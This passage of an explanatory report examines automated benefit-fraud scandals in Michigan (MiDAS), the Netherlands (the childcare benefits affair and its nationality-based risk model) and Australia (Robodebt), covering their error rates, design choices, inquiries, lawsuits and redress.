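|---|---|---|
| Computer-decided, first results (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Staff involved, interim results (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer-decided, final results (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff involved, final results (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings, final results (August 2017) | 62,784 | 70% |

The final figures cover 49,910 people, more than the roughly 40,000 in the agency's May statement. They exclude 4,955 cases that had already been through an appeal. The agency did not explain why it counted so many more computer-decided cases. If the 40,195 computer-decided cases include the 22,427 reviewed first, the agency overturned about 74% of the others. The 85% figure therefore describes computer-decided cases as a whole better than the widely cited 93%.

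The agency overturned 44% of the findings that involved staff, a very high error rate for accusations of fraud but about half the rate for findings made without staff. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of cases that reached an investigator, since the agency did not assign them at random.

The agency's interim results show why staff did not catch more of the errors. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Excluding those cases lowers the reversal rate from 47.5% to about 20%. An investigator who saw wages listed for every week had little reason to suspect that the agency had calculated them by dividing a quarterly total.

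Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the agency already had relevant information that had arrived after the original decision. In 5%, there had been no overpayment, so there could be no fraud.

A reversed fraud finding did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. In its August statement, the agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the interim results, in which averaged wages accounted for most reversals. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers did not. In these cases, often neither the agency nor the claimant could show whether there had been an overpayment. The review is good evidence that the agency had no proper basis for most of its fraud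 findings, but it does not show how many of the accused owed nothing.

Many people had paid nothing by the time the agency reviewed their cases. The agency owed refunds in only 13% of the interim reversals, and refunds from the whole review totaled $20.8 million. That total excludes other harm, such as the bankruptcies of three of the five claimants in the federal lawsuit, although other debts may have contributed to those.

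### What the agency wanted from the system

CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, advised the state and helped it write the tender for MiDAS. The tender required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". The system also had to issue decisions from existing information when someone had not answered a questionnaire. The finding of fraud by default, without a human decision, therefore followed from the state's written requirements.

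CSG also reviewed how the agency detected fraud and collected overpayments, and recommended improvements to both. It advised the agency to average earnings when the employer had not responded and the claimant had not given credible figures, and the agency adopted this advice. It wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive. It also suggested removing some questionnaire answers that led to findings of no fraud, such as the option to say that an overpayment was a mistake. These recommendations are direct evidence that the consultants wanted the agency to find more fraud.

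Some of CSG's other advice would have protected claimants. It proposed clearer questionnaires that stated the evidence and the possible penalty, and it wanted an examiner to review each decision the system recommended. The agency did neither. Even under CSG's plan, though, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject the system's recommendation but not to accept it.

MiDAS was also meant to save money. Open Minds summarises the Auditor General's list of goals for the system, which includes lower operating costs along with better service, accuracy and security. A wish to spend less on staff helps explain why the agency automated its decisions, but not why an unanswered questionnaire counted as fraud. It would have cost no more for a computer to record an ordinary overpayment, which carries no fraud penalty.

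Federal pressure to reduce overpayments was growing while the agency planned the system. The Department of Labor's Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme was already estimating error rates from samples of payments. *Employment Need vs. Capacity* describes how President Obama's November 2009 executive order made improper payments a priority across the government, including in unemployment insurance. The Department also had national strategies for reducing these payments, and U.S. Department of Labor OIG's *Recovery Act* (2015) examined how well California had carried them out. All states faced this pressure, so it cannot by itself explain why Michigan built the system it did.

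Congress added to the pressure with the Trade Adjustment Assistance Extension Act of 2011, which required states to charge a penalty on overpayments due to fraud. The act passed in October, two months after the software company FAST Enterprises signed its contract to build MiDAS, so it cannot have prompted the project. It also set only a minimum penalty, and Michigan's fourfold penalty came from state law.

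MiDAS was also poorly suited to lowering an error rate based on a sample of payments, because finding fraud a year or two after the last payment does not make that payment correct. Detecting fraud could lower the rate only indirectly, for example by deterring other claimants or stopping benefits to someone still receiving them. The design fits much better with a goal of finding more fraud and recovering more money. The court's accounts of how the agency designed the system mention neither a fraud quota nor a target error rate, so any link between the design and a specific target is an inference.

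The Department of Labor, which measured the overpayments, objected to how Michigan pursued them. In September 2015, one of its administrators told Moffett-Massey that every fraud finding required a full investigation and that "the determination may not be made by an automated system". In November, the Department formally found that the practice had broken federal regulations. It also disallowed using averaged wages to prove fraud.

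These objections carried some weight because federal funding was at stake. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Levin warned in May 2016 that Michigan would lose access to administrative money if it did not review the cases, and WDET reported that $100 million was at risk. Michigan and the Department are still in dispute over funding. In October 2026, Michigan and 13 other states sued the Department for taking back several million dollars meant for improving these systems, according to Hedin (2026), in *Michigan, 13 other states suing Trump administration over termination of unemployment funding*.

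### The penalty fund

Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud went into the agency's contingent fund. Michigan Public (2016) reported that these sums had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. Levin called for a full audit.

The agency had a large financial incentive to classify overpayments as fraud. It could ask Cahoo for $7,095 if it classified the overpayment as a mistake, or $35,475 if it classified it as fraud. The Hill reports that the system was finding about five times as much fraud as usual, so the agency could expect many more penalties, even if it collected only some of them.

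MiDAS cannot account for all of the fund's growth. WDET reported that Michigan had imposed roughly $60 million in penalties on about 30,000 people flagged in 2014 and 2015. Even if the agency had collected all of it, the money would explain only about 40% of the increase since 2011. The timing of the growth is also weak evidence of a motive, because the balance would be expected to grow if the system found too much fraud for any reason. The fund did give the agency and the legislature a financial reason to leave the system alone, but the court's accounts of the design do not connect the fund to the rules the agency chose.

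Years later, state auditors found that the agency had undercalculated fraud penalties about half the time over a 20-month period and might have missed another $840 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. They blamed this partly on incorrect programming of the agency's fraud detection software. Earlier audits had criticised how the agency treated the people it accused. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), for instance, describes the auditors' finding that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it suspected them.

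### The lawsuits

The first major case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, was a federal lawsuit against agency officials. In the settlement, the state agreed to stop collecting debts that the automated system had created and to review the fraud findings. The agency also agreed to send fraud decisions by mail as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and delay collection during an appeal (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017)). Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

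Claimants won money through *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action in the state courts. A 2019 decision by the Michigan Supreme Court reduced the number who could qualify, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). In July 2022, the court ruled that claimants could seek money from the state, and the legislature then set aside $20 million for a settlement (SBAM, *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit*, 2022).

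The Court of Claims gave final approval to the Bauserman class action settlement in January 2024, and payments were due to begin within weeks. More than 3,000 people share the money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, published by the claimants' lawyers at Pitt Law PC. That works out at less than $6,700 each on average. One of the lawyers, Michael Pitt, told Bridge Michigan that every class member would receive more than they had lost, and that those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the fraud accusation would receive substantial extra compensation.

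Most of the accused receive nothing from this settlement. The class includes only people whom the state forced to pay, or whose tax refunds it took, without giving them a chance to respond (Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023)). Someone who spent two years under a false accusation but never paid does not qualify. The agency's director, Julia Dale, welcomed the approval and said the case had pointed out "the limitations of our existing computer system" (Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)), though that system had followed rules the agency gave it.

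In the third case, *Cahoo*, the five claimants sued three contractors and 19 agency employees. By 2019 the courts had narrowed the case to a single claim, that the state had taken property without due process. The district court later refused to let the case proceed as a class action and dismissed the claim of one of the five, Hyon Pak.

The agency's leaders argued that they had not known the practice was forbidden. Moffett-Massey testified that nobody had used automatic fraud decisions before and that staff had no reason to think them illegal. She told the Department of Labor that her staff had spent "countless hours" searching the rules without finding a limit. But Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, said he had unsuccessfully advised a director of the agency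 against the decision trees for fraud. The court could not tell whether he had warned Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. Moffett-Massey ordered the automatic decisions shut off in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

In June 2023, the federal appeals court granted Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity. In its opinion, available as FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court relied on the fact that the four remaining claimants' benefits had ended before the agency accused them. The agency then sent them notices and gave them a chance to appeal, and took money or refused new benefits only months or years later. The judges held that no earlier case had clearly established that this was unconstitutional, and did not decide whether it was. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that the panel was split and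 sharply criticised the state's system.

The contractors, FAST and CSG, both blamed the agency. FAST argued that it had followed instructions in good faith because the agency had written the logic trees, and it called automatic adjudication a "myth". CSG argued that it had only given advice and managed the project, and had no power to set policy. In 2021, the district court refused to rule for either company before trial. It noted that FAST had agreed to configure "almost all aspects" of MiDAS and make its letters comply with the law, and that the agency's mistakes were a foreseeable result of CSG's advice. The ruling did not establish that the companies were liable, because a judge at that stage must read disputed evidence in the claimants' favour. The claims against both companies were still pending when the appeals court ruled in 2023.

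## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often over small errors in their paperwork, and demanded repayments that could equal a year's wages. The affair brought down the government in January 2021. The agency used a self-learning model to choose which applications officials would review, which is why many people know the affair as an algorithm scandal. The model did not issue fraud findings itself, as Michigan's software did, and some of the worst treatment of parents did not involve it.

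### A benefit paid before anyone checked it

The Dutch government created the childcare benefit in 2005 to refund part of what parents pay for registered childcare while they work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the refund at up to 96% of the cost for low-income households and 33.3% for high-income ones. About 583,000 households were receiving the benefit in 2020, according to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority.

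The Ministry of Social Affairs sets the rules and provides the budget. The benefits office of the tax administration, part of the Ministry of Finance, pays the money. It paid parents an advance within eight weeks, usually before it could check anything, and worked out the final amount later. Parents then had to repay any excess. Until 2011 its computer system was so poor that the office checked claims only after paying them, sometimes as much as five years later.

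*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) is the fullest account of what went wrong. A committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, wrote it after questioning ministers and senior officials under oath. It traces part of the problem to the original law. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would let the office depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the office had so many payments to make that it had to work like a machine, and that exceptions would disrupt it. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

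### All or nothing

If officials found a fault in a parent's file, such as a missing signature or a contribution not paid in full, they reduced the benefit for the whole year to zero. The parent then had to repay all of it, though the money had usually already gone to the childcare provider.

For example, a low-income family with childcare costs of €15,000 receives a benefit of 96%, or €14,400. The family should pay the other €600 itself but pays only €300. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it must repay the full €14,400. If the office instead based the benefit on the €14,700 the provider received, the family would be entitled to €14,112 and would owe €288. The rule took the most from low-income parents because their benefits were the largest. A high-income family with the same costs receives about €5,000, so the same fault would cost it roughly a third as much.

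Neither the law nor the debates on it called for this approach. In 2009 the benefits office asked the state's lawyer whether it could set the benefit at zero when a parent had not paid the contribution. The lawyer replied that the office should assess each case individually and that the law allowed a proportionate reduction. The lawyer added that the strict reading was arguable. The office chose the strict reading because it regarded the parents as fraudsters, and defended it in court. The Council of State upheld it. The office then extended the rule to administrative faults, and the judges accepted that too.

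The court rulings made the rule hard to change, even for ministers who disliked it. In the Appelbloesem case, childminders had returned parents' contributions as gifts under contracts with a childminding agency. Officials warned Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, in October 2012 that full recovery could cost these parents as much as a typical annual salary. Weekers decided to collect only the missing contributions. Two days after he approved a detailed plan for this, the Council of State upheld full recovery from one of the parents. Officials then advised him that the law allowed nothing else, and collection began in June 2013. Some parents had to repay more than €30,000.

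In late 2014 the tax administration itself proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. Officials at Social Affairs did not want the change. Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, supported it but never raised it with the social affairs minister. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019, and the cabinet introduced proportionate recovery that December.

A second practice made the debts much harder to repay. Parents could normally ask for a repayment plan based on their income, and the office stopped active collection after two years. But it refused such a plan if it thought the debt resulted from intent or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, and if they fell behind, the tax administration could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes.

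The office applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later reviewed a sample and judged 94% of the labels unjustified by current standards. The office could therefore rarely justify a label with such severe consequences. The 94% includes cases in which officials had failed to record or explain their reasons, so not everyone in that group was necessarily innocent.

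The office also considered the size of the debt, which made parents who received childcare benefit especially likely to get the label. A memo from February 2016 proposed giving the label automatically to any parent who owed more than €3,000, so that the office could deal quickly with 7,000 requests for repayment plans. Amnesty International describes this as the office's practice, but the Tweede Kamer committee, which received the memo only after its last hearing, says it was still unknown what happened to the proposal.

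### The Bulgarian fraud and the ministerial committee

Dutch politicians were already tightening enforcement before the affair that made fraud a national priority. The 2010 coalition agreement promised tougher action on fraud and imposed large cuts on the tax administration. A law that took effect in January 2013 raised penalties across social security to meet savings set in that agreement. The government expected the law to bring in €25 million a year from childcare benefits. Several witnesses told the committee that this sum put little pressure on anyone. Lodewijk Asscher, then social affairs minister, testified that the ministry had bigger problems than €25 million during a deep recession, when falling employment was already reducing spending on the benefit.

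In spring 2013 the Dutch media reported that a criminal gang had been bringing people from Bulgaria, registering them at Dutch addresses and opening bank accounts for them. The gang claimed benefits in their names, gave them a little cash and sent them home. The "Bulgarian fraud" involved housing and healthcare benefits, which were paid by the same office as childcare benefits. Weekers visited the office's staff that June and told them that the limit had been reached. He also told parliament that stricter checks could affect honest people, for instance by delaying their payments.

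The same month, the cabinet set up a ministerial committee on fraud, chaired by Prime Minister Mark Rutte. It called for the government to fight fraud with every available means and required a business case for each new measure. Ivo Opstelten, the justice minister who had proposed the committee, wanted numerical targets for how much money ministries would collect. Rutte testified that hard targets were unwise because a ministry that missed one might have to find the money elsewhere in its budget.

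The ministerial committee had less influence on childcare benefits than its prominence suggests. It did not discuss the benefits office's cases. In late 2013 it softened a letter to parliament so that the letter distinguished fraud from honest mistakes and called for proportionate action, but by then the office had adopted its harsh approach. Rutte conceded, however, that the ministers' emphasis on fraud may have made some officials feel they could cross the line.

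### The €25 million business case

The target that managers actually worked to came from a funding deal between ministries. The coalition had promised €157 million for stronger tax enforcement, and in May 2013 a senior official at Social Affairs urged the tax administration to spend some of it on checking benefits. The Ministry of Finance drew up a business case that gave the benefits office €25 million a year for extra checks, including €16.5 million from the childcare budget at Social Affairs. In return, the office had to save at least €25 million a year by paying out less money in error. This was separate from the €25 million expected from the 2013 law.

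The Dutch benefits office had a savings target rather than a limit on its error rate. Gerard Blankestijn, then its director, testified that the ministries wanted to recover their money through benefits not paid. The office called the plan the "Fraud business case", but Blankestijn said the savings came from ordinary work, such as rejecting applications from people who did not live in the Netherlands. Amnesty International describes the arrangement as a requirement to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of detecting them. Blankestijn's account fits the terms of the deal better, but under either account the arrangement rewarded the office for taking money away from claimants.

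The all-or-nothing rule made such a target much easier to reach. If the office could count the full amount in the example above, it could save €25 million by setting fewer than 1,740 benefits to zero, whereas reclaiming only €288 per family would take about 87,000 families. A wrongly refused benefit would also look like a saving until the parent got the decision overturned.

The target affected how the office used its staff. The office hired about 100 people with the money, starting in April 2014, and its managers used the €25 million target to guide their decisions until 2019. In late 2018, they moved staff from handling parents' objections to carrying out extra checks so that they could meet the target. This delayed a process that could have revealed the office's mistakes. On her second working day that December, the new director had to postpone decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks.

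There is less evidence that the target shaped the rules or the design of the model. The office had adopted the all-or-nothing approach years before the business case, and the tax administration asked to soften it in 2014, after the target was in place. Weekers told the committee that he knew about the business case but did not know that managers were using it to guide their decisions. He saw nothing wrong with a business case unless people treated it as a target. An advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner had called the business case a wholly improper incentive that led to a form of "moral corruption".

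### How the model chose applications

Weekers's main response to the Bulgarian fraud was to check more applications before paying them. The computer system the office had introduced from 2011 made this possible on a large scale. From 2013 the office used a risk classification model to select applications for its staff to look at.

The model learned from past applications that the office had marked correct or incorrect, and it gave higher scores to new applications that resembled the incorrect ones. Its purpose was to predict errors, not fraud. If the office had marked applications incorrect for a missing signature alone, the model would have learned to pick out parents who struggled with paperwork as well as parents who had claimed for childcare that did not exist.

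The risk-scoring system used several dozen indicators, including the number of children and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Each indicator that applied added points according to its weight, and the total was the risk score. The office automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest to an official for review.

The official reviewing an application received no explanation of its score. A reviewer who knew that a high score came from, say, an unusual number of reported childcare hours could have checked the hours and moved on. Without a reason, the reviewer had to look for anything that might be wrong, and under the all-or-nothing rule almost any fault was enough for a parent to lose the whole benefit. Reviewers could ask parents for more documents and could label an application fraudulent. Many parents could not find out what the office thought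 was wrong or which document was missing. According to Amnesty International, the office also suspended a parent's payments as soon as the model selected the application.

The use of nationality is the best-documented defect. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the data protection authority fined the finance minister, dates the practice from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Being foreign raised the chance of a check in combination with other indicators, but did not trigger one by itself. In a hypothetical system that reviewed every application scoring 50 points or more and added ten points for being non-Dutch, a Dutch family with 45 points from the other indicators would be paid automatically, while a foreign family with the same 45 points would face a review.

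The minister told the authority that the office had added the indicator because of what earlier checks had found. Such findings can mislead if officials have checked one group more than another. For example, 10% of applications might contain errors both among 1,000 from Dutch applicants and among 1,000 from foreign applicants. If officials checked 100 of the Dutch applications and 500 of the foreign ones, they could expect to find 10 errors in the Dutch applications and 50 in the foreign ones. A model that treats every unchecked application as correct would estimate that foreign applicants had five times the error rate of Dutch applicants, while a model trained only on the checked applications would estimate the same rate for both groups.

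The office deliberately searched for people of some nationalities. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, it investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials found them by querying databases, separately from the risk model. They also used nationality in other searches for organised fraud, and some called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

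The model treated anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, even if they also had another nationality, so a parent with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality got no extra points from the nationality indicator. The office also kept records of Dutch applicants' other nationalities. This was a separate violation, which accounts of the scandal often confuse with the model's use of nationality.

### The CAF investigations

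The most notorious cases began with the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), which a group of senior tax officials set up in August 2013 to combat "facilitators", people who made large-scale fraud possible. In childcare, these were mostly agencies that matched parents with childminders. The team followed up tips from tax staff and municipal health inspectors and visited childminders and agencies. It then advised the benefits office, but had no power to stop payments itself.

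The benefits office often responded by acting against all of a suspected agency's customers. Until mid-2016 it commonly used a "soft stop", which ended every parent's benefit on a set future date unless the parent proved entitlement before then. Officials asked for many documents, sent no reminders and treated a small gap in the evidence as grounds to reclaim everything. In February 2014 the senior officials lowered the standard for stopping benefits from "serious doubt" to "reasonable doubt". Blankestijn testified that staff were under heavy pressure to tackle fraud.

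That same month the officials reviewed CAF's work. Hans Blokpoel, the executive responsible for the team, said its dilemma was that it dealt with groups of customers in which 80% were "wrong" and 20% "right". The Tweede Kamer committee found no data behind these figures, and Blokpoel testified that they were assumptions. He had meant them as a warning that honest parents would suffer, but the head of the tax administration, Peter Veld, accepted the approach anyway. The officials agreed to tell their political superiors about the dilemma, but the item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. Wiebes could not recall hearing about it.

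Even if the 80% figure had been right, it could not have justified treating everyone in a group as suspect. It also came without a definition of "wrong". The definition matters because, according to the plan for a separate anti-fraud project at Social Affairs, 80% of childminding agencies lacked timesheets and most had faulty contracts. Officials who demanded complete paperwork would therefore find faults in most files at almost any agency, even where there was no fraud. The high rate of faults would then appear to confirm the original suspicion.

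In the CAF 11 case, the benefits office decided on 10 April 2014 to stop payments to about 302 parents who used the childminding agency Dadim. The case had started with two tips from health inspectors in 2011. CAF had visited 16 childminders but did not inspect the agency's records until late May, more than a month after the decision. Tax investigators and prosecutors then concluded that Dadim had not committed fraud. Under the officials' 80/20 assumption, about 60 of the parents would have been honest.

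The form ordering the stop gave no adequate reason for it, and the employee who issued it worked for both CAF and the benefits office. The Council of State later condemned how the office had stopped the payments. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, criticised the office's treatment of 232 of the families as disproportionately harsh. Senior officials and ministers still regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case until 2019. CAF's investigations of childcare providers often led the office to stop parents' benefits but almost never resulted in prosecutions.

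### How much harm the model caused

The timing suggests that the model was not the main cause. The office adopted the all-or-nothing rule after 2009 and was already applying it to whole groups of parents before it had the model. Officials chose the CAF 11 parents because of the agency those parents used. As far as the data protection authority could establish, the nationality indicator came into use almost two years after that decision. The judges who rejected parents' appeals were ruling on the office's reading of the law, and their rulings affected parents regardless of how the office had selected them.

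The consequences of a flag also depended mainly on the all-or-nothing recovery rule. If recovery had been proportionate, a family that the model wrongly ranked as high-risk might have had to wait for its money, send in some documents and perhaps repay a few hundred euros. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an official who opened the same file at random, without the model, could still have demanded the whole year's benefit.

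But the model did cause harm. It scored applications continuously, so it could select parents who had no connection with a suspected agency and expose them to the rule. If Amnesty is right that selection immediately led to suspension, some parents lost money before an official had found anything wrong. When a foreign parent's nationality made the difference between automatic approval and a review, the model directly caused discrimination, even if the reviewer then found a real mistake.

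Manual investigations may also have influenced automated selection. In February 2014 the senior officials decided to add information from CAF files to their risk selection methods. If those files entered the model's training data, unproven suspicions about an agency's customers could have raised the scores of similar parents elsewhere. The committee's account does not establish that this happened.

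The two main sources do not establish how many families the model harmed. The Tweede Kamer excluded risk profiles from the committee's remit because the data protection authority was already investigating them, so the committee's focus on other causes does not show that the model was harmless. Amnesty International studied the model but calls it a "small but important" part of the scandal. The cabinet admitted in 2021 that the tax administration was more likely to investigate parents with foreign or dual nationality. The model's nationality indicator gave no extra points to Dutch parents with a second nationality, so officials' own searches or other indicators in the model must explain why those parents were more likely to be investigated.

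The evidence therefore suggests that a small mistake could ruin a family mainly because of the all-or-nothing rule and the courts that upheld it. The model and the CAF investigations affected which families this happened to.

### The inquiries and the fine

The parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax administration for treating parents as a group and labelling them deliberate fraudsters. It also blamed cabinet and parliament for passing a law with no room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for failing for years to protect people from a practice that the law did not require. It found that ministers had initiated the tougher approach to fraud, but that Weekers and Wiebes had not known all the details of how officials carried it out. The committee also criticised the government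 for repeatedly giving parliament late, incomplete or incorrect information. The cabinet resigned the following month.

The data protection authority also had trouble getting accurate information. In July 2017 the tax administration told the authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office acknowledged that these statements were incorrect or incomplete. In a July 2020 report, the authority identified three unlawful uses of nationality, and in November 2021 it fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for them. The table shows the periods the fine covered.

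| Use of nationality | Period | Also discriminatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records of Dutch applicants' other nationalities | January 2016 to June 2020 | No such finding |
| Indicator in the risk classification model | March 2016 to October 2018 | Yes |
| Searches for organised fraud | January 2016 to February 2019 | Yes |

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the model did not need nationality because the office could have used less intrusive information. The minister had accepted all the findings in September 2020 and conceded that the indicator lacked a proper objective basis. But when Amnesty presented its own conclusions in August 2021, the government replied that considering whether someone was a Dutch citizen did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty reasonably rejected this, since a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship still separates people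 by nationality.

Amnesty International went further than the authority and called the model a form of racial profiling. It also objected to the model's secrecy, because reviewers could not see the reasons for a score and parents therefore could not challenge them. It asked the government to ban the use of nationality and ethnicity in risk scores for law enforcement, and to ban self-learning algorithms from public decisions that have legal effects or a major impact on people. The second ban would cover far more than this model, including systems that give reviewers good explanations. It would also not have changed the all-or-nothing rule.

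Parliament then ordered a broader inquiry into why the scandal had been possible and how the government fought fraud in general. The House of Representatives' report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), appeared in February 2024. *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision presents*, the House's English summary, gives the main conclusion that all three branches of government had been blind to their "inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens" and had violated people's fundamental rights. In its response, the Dutch cabinet recalled that its predecessor had called the scandal a "black page" in the history of Dutch government.

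### Redress

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud, and more to those with larger losses. The Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), the cabinet's reply to the first inquiry, included a decision to pay a flat sum quickly. The flat payment spared parents from proving their losses to the office that had ignored their evidence.

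By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received €30,000 or more. The government had therefore paid at least €570 million, nearly 23 times the annual savings that the business case required of the benefits office. Not all of those parents were victims of the business case, and the office's checks also stopped some incorrect payments. Still, the savings target did not include the cost of compensating people for mistakes.

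Working out compensation for individual losses was much slower. Ministries and agencies cooperated poorly, and politicians kept changing the scheme, which was so complicated that it was almost unworkable. Amnesty reported in 2021 that some parents would have to wait years. The 2024 inquiry did not assess whether the compensation was adequate. Its committee explained in written answers published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, that this was outside its remit.

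Money could not repair all the damage. Some families had lost their homes or broken up, and the authorities had taken children from some families into care. *Erfenis van onrecht* ("Legacy of injustice"), a 2025 report by a separate commission, the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, examines what happened to these children. It describes lasting effects, including damaged relationships with their parents.

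## Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2015–2019

Under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt, the Australian government used tax records to claim that people owed it money for benefits they had received years earlier. A computer spread a person's recorded earnings evenly over the year. If this average was higher than the earnings the person had declared while on benefits, the government demanded repayment of the apparent overpayment unless the person could supply better evidence. The scheme wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

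Australian officials estimated the savings while they were still designing the scheme, whereas Dutch officials had adopted the all-or-nothing rule before they had a savings target. The Australian estimate depended on income averaging. When colleagues warned that averaging was inconsistent with the law, the officials kept most of the estimated savings but removed averaging from the description that went to Cabinet.

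The Department of Human Services paid benefits and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit policy and law. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later investigated both. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of what went wrong. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces the proposal through officials' emails, almost hour by hour.

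### A backlog of mismatches

Human Services had been comparing its records with the tax office's for years. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, often as a single total for the financial year, while benefit recipients declared their earnings every fortnight. Compliance officers treated a mismatch as a reason to look at the file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

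The comparison flagged 260,000 people for the 2013–14 financial year, but the department had enough staff to review only about 30,000 of the riskiest cases. In October 2014, officials counted 866,857 mismatches from the previous three financial years that nobody had looked at.

Jason Ryman, an official in the department's compliance branch, had already proposed in June 2014 to deal with them by using the tax data itself to decide what people had been entitled to. He noted that department policy allowed averaging only as a last resort, when neither the recipient nor anyone else could supply the details. If a computer could average everyone's earnings, the department could go through the whole backlog without contacting employers. That November, Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for payment integrity, predicted savings approaching A$1 billion over four years.

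Ministers wanted proposals of this kind. The coalition government elected in 2013 had made controlling the budget its second priority, and in July 2014 the social services minister proposed a government-wide strategy for recovering debts from the public. Scott Morrison, who took over the ministry in December 2014, asked Human Services for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending, especially against fraud. He told an interviewer he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

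Withnell's team put the backlog proposal into the brief for Morrison. In their draft of 9 January 2015, they predicted gross savings of A$1.2 billion, more than the combined cost of the other proposals in the brief. The officials' emails do not show Morrison asking for a particular sum. Human Services came up with the number itself, and it became a savings target when the government put it in the Budget.

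### How averaging disappeared from the proposal

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that someone who lost work in March could get help that month. In November 2014, a policy official at Social Services advised that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and could produce the wrong debt. The official could not see how the government would defend such a debt in a tribunal or court. In December, one of the department's lawyers agreed, more cautiously, that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

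Social Services was slow to pass this on. Two of its officials later testified that they had found the proposal laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but they had not told Human Services this. On 20 January 2015, Social Services objected firmly in writing, warning that the proposal would fundamentally change how the government assessed income and that neither current policy nor the law supported it.

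Two days later, officials from both departments discussed the proposal by phone. Andrew Whitecross of Social Services argued that averaging could not by itself prove an overpayment. It could help identify possible overpayments, but only among people who had received benefits for the whole period covered by the tax record. He also thought that small discrepancies were unlikely to reflect misreporting and should not count towards the savings. According to Whitecross, Withnell did not dispute any of this. He replied that Human Services lacked the staff to collect the extra information, and that it would not achieve the A$1.2 billion if it left those cases out.

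Whitecross's account is the most direct evidence that the savings estimate shaped the debt-raising rule. According to Whitecross, Withnell rejected the option of dropping the doubtful cases and automating the search for the rest because it would save too little. Withnell had a practical reason to automate, since his staff could not review 866,857 files by hand, but he could have automated the search without keeping the doubtful cases.

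That afternoon, Withnell sent his superior, Malisa Golightly, a version of the proposal that no longer mentioned averaging or the need to change the law. A colleague also drafted a question asking the department's lawyers directly whether averaging was allowed. Ryman told the colleague to hold it back, writing that "we are very safe based on the policy advice we have to date".

Social Services got its legal warning restored to the minute that went to Morrison on 12 February. The minute did not mention averaging by name, but it included the department's advice that the law would have to change. On 20 February he agreed that officials should develop the proposal and that the two departments should keep considering changes to policy and law.

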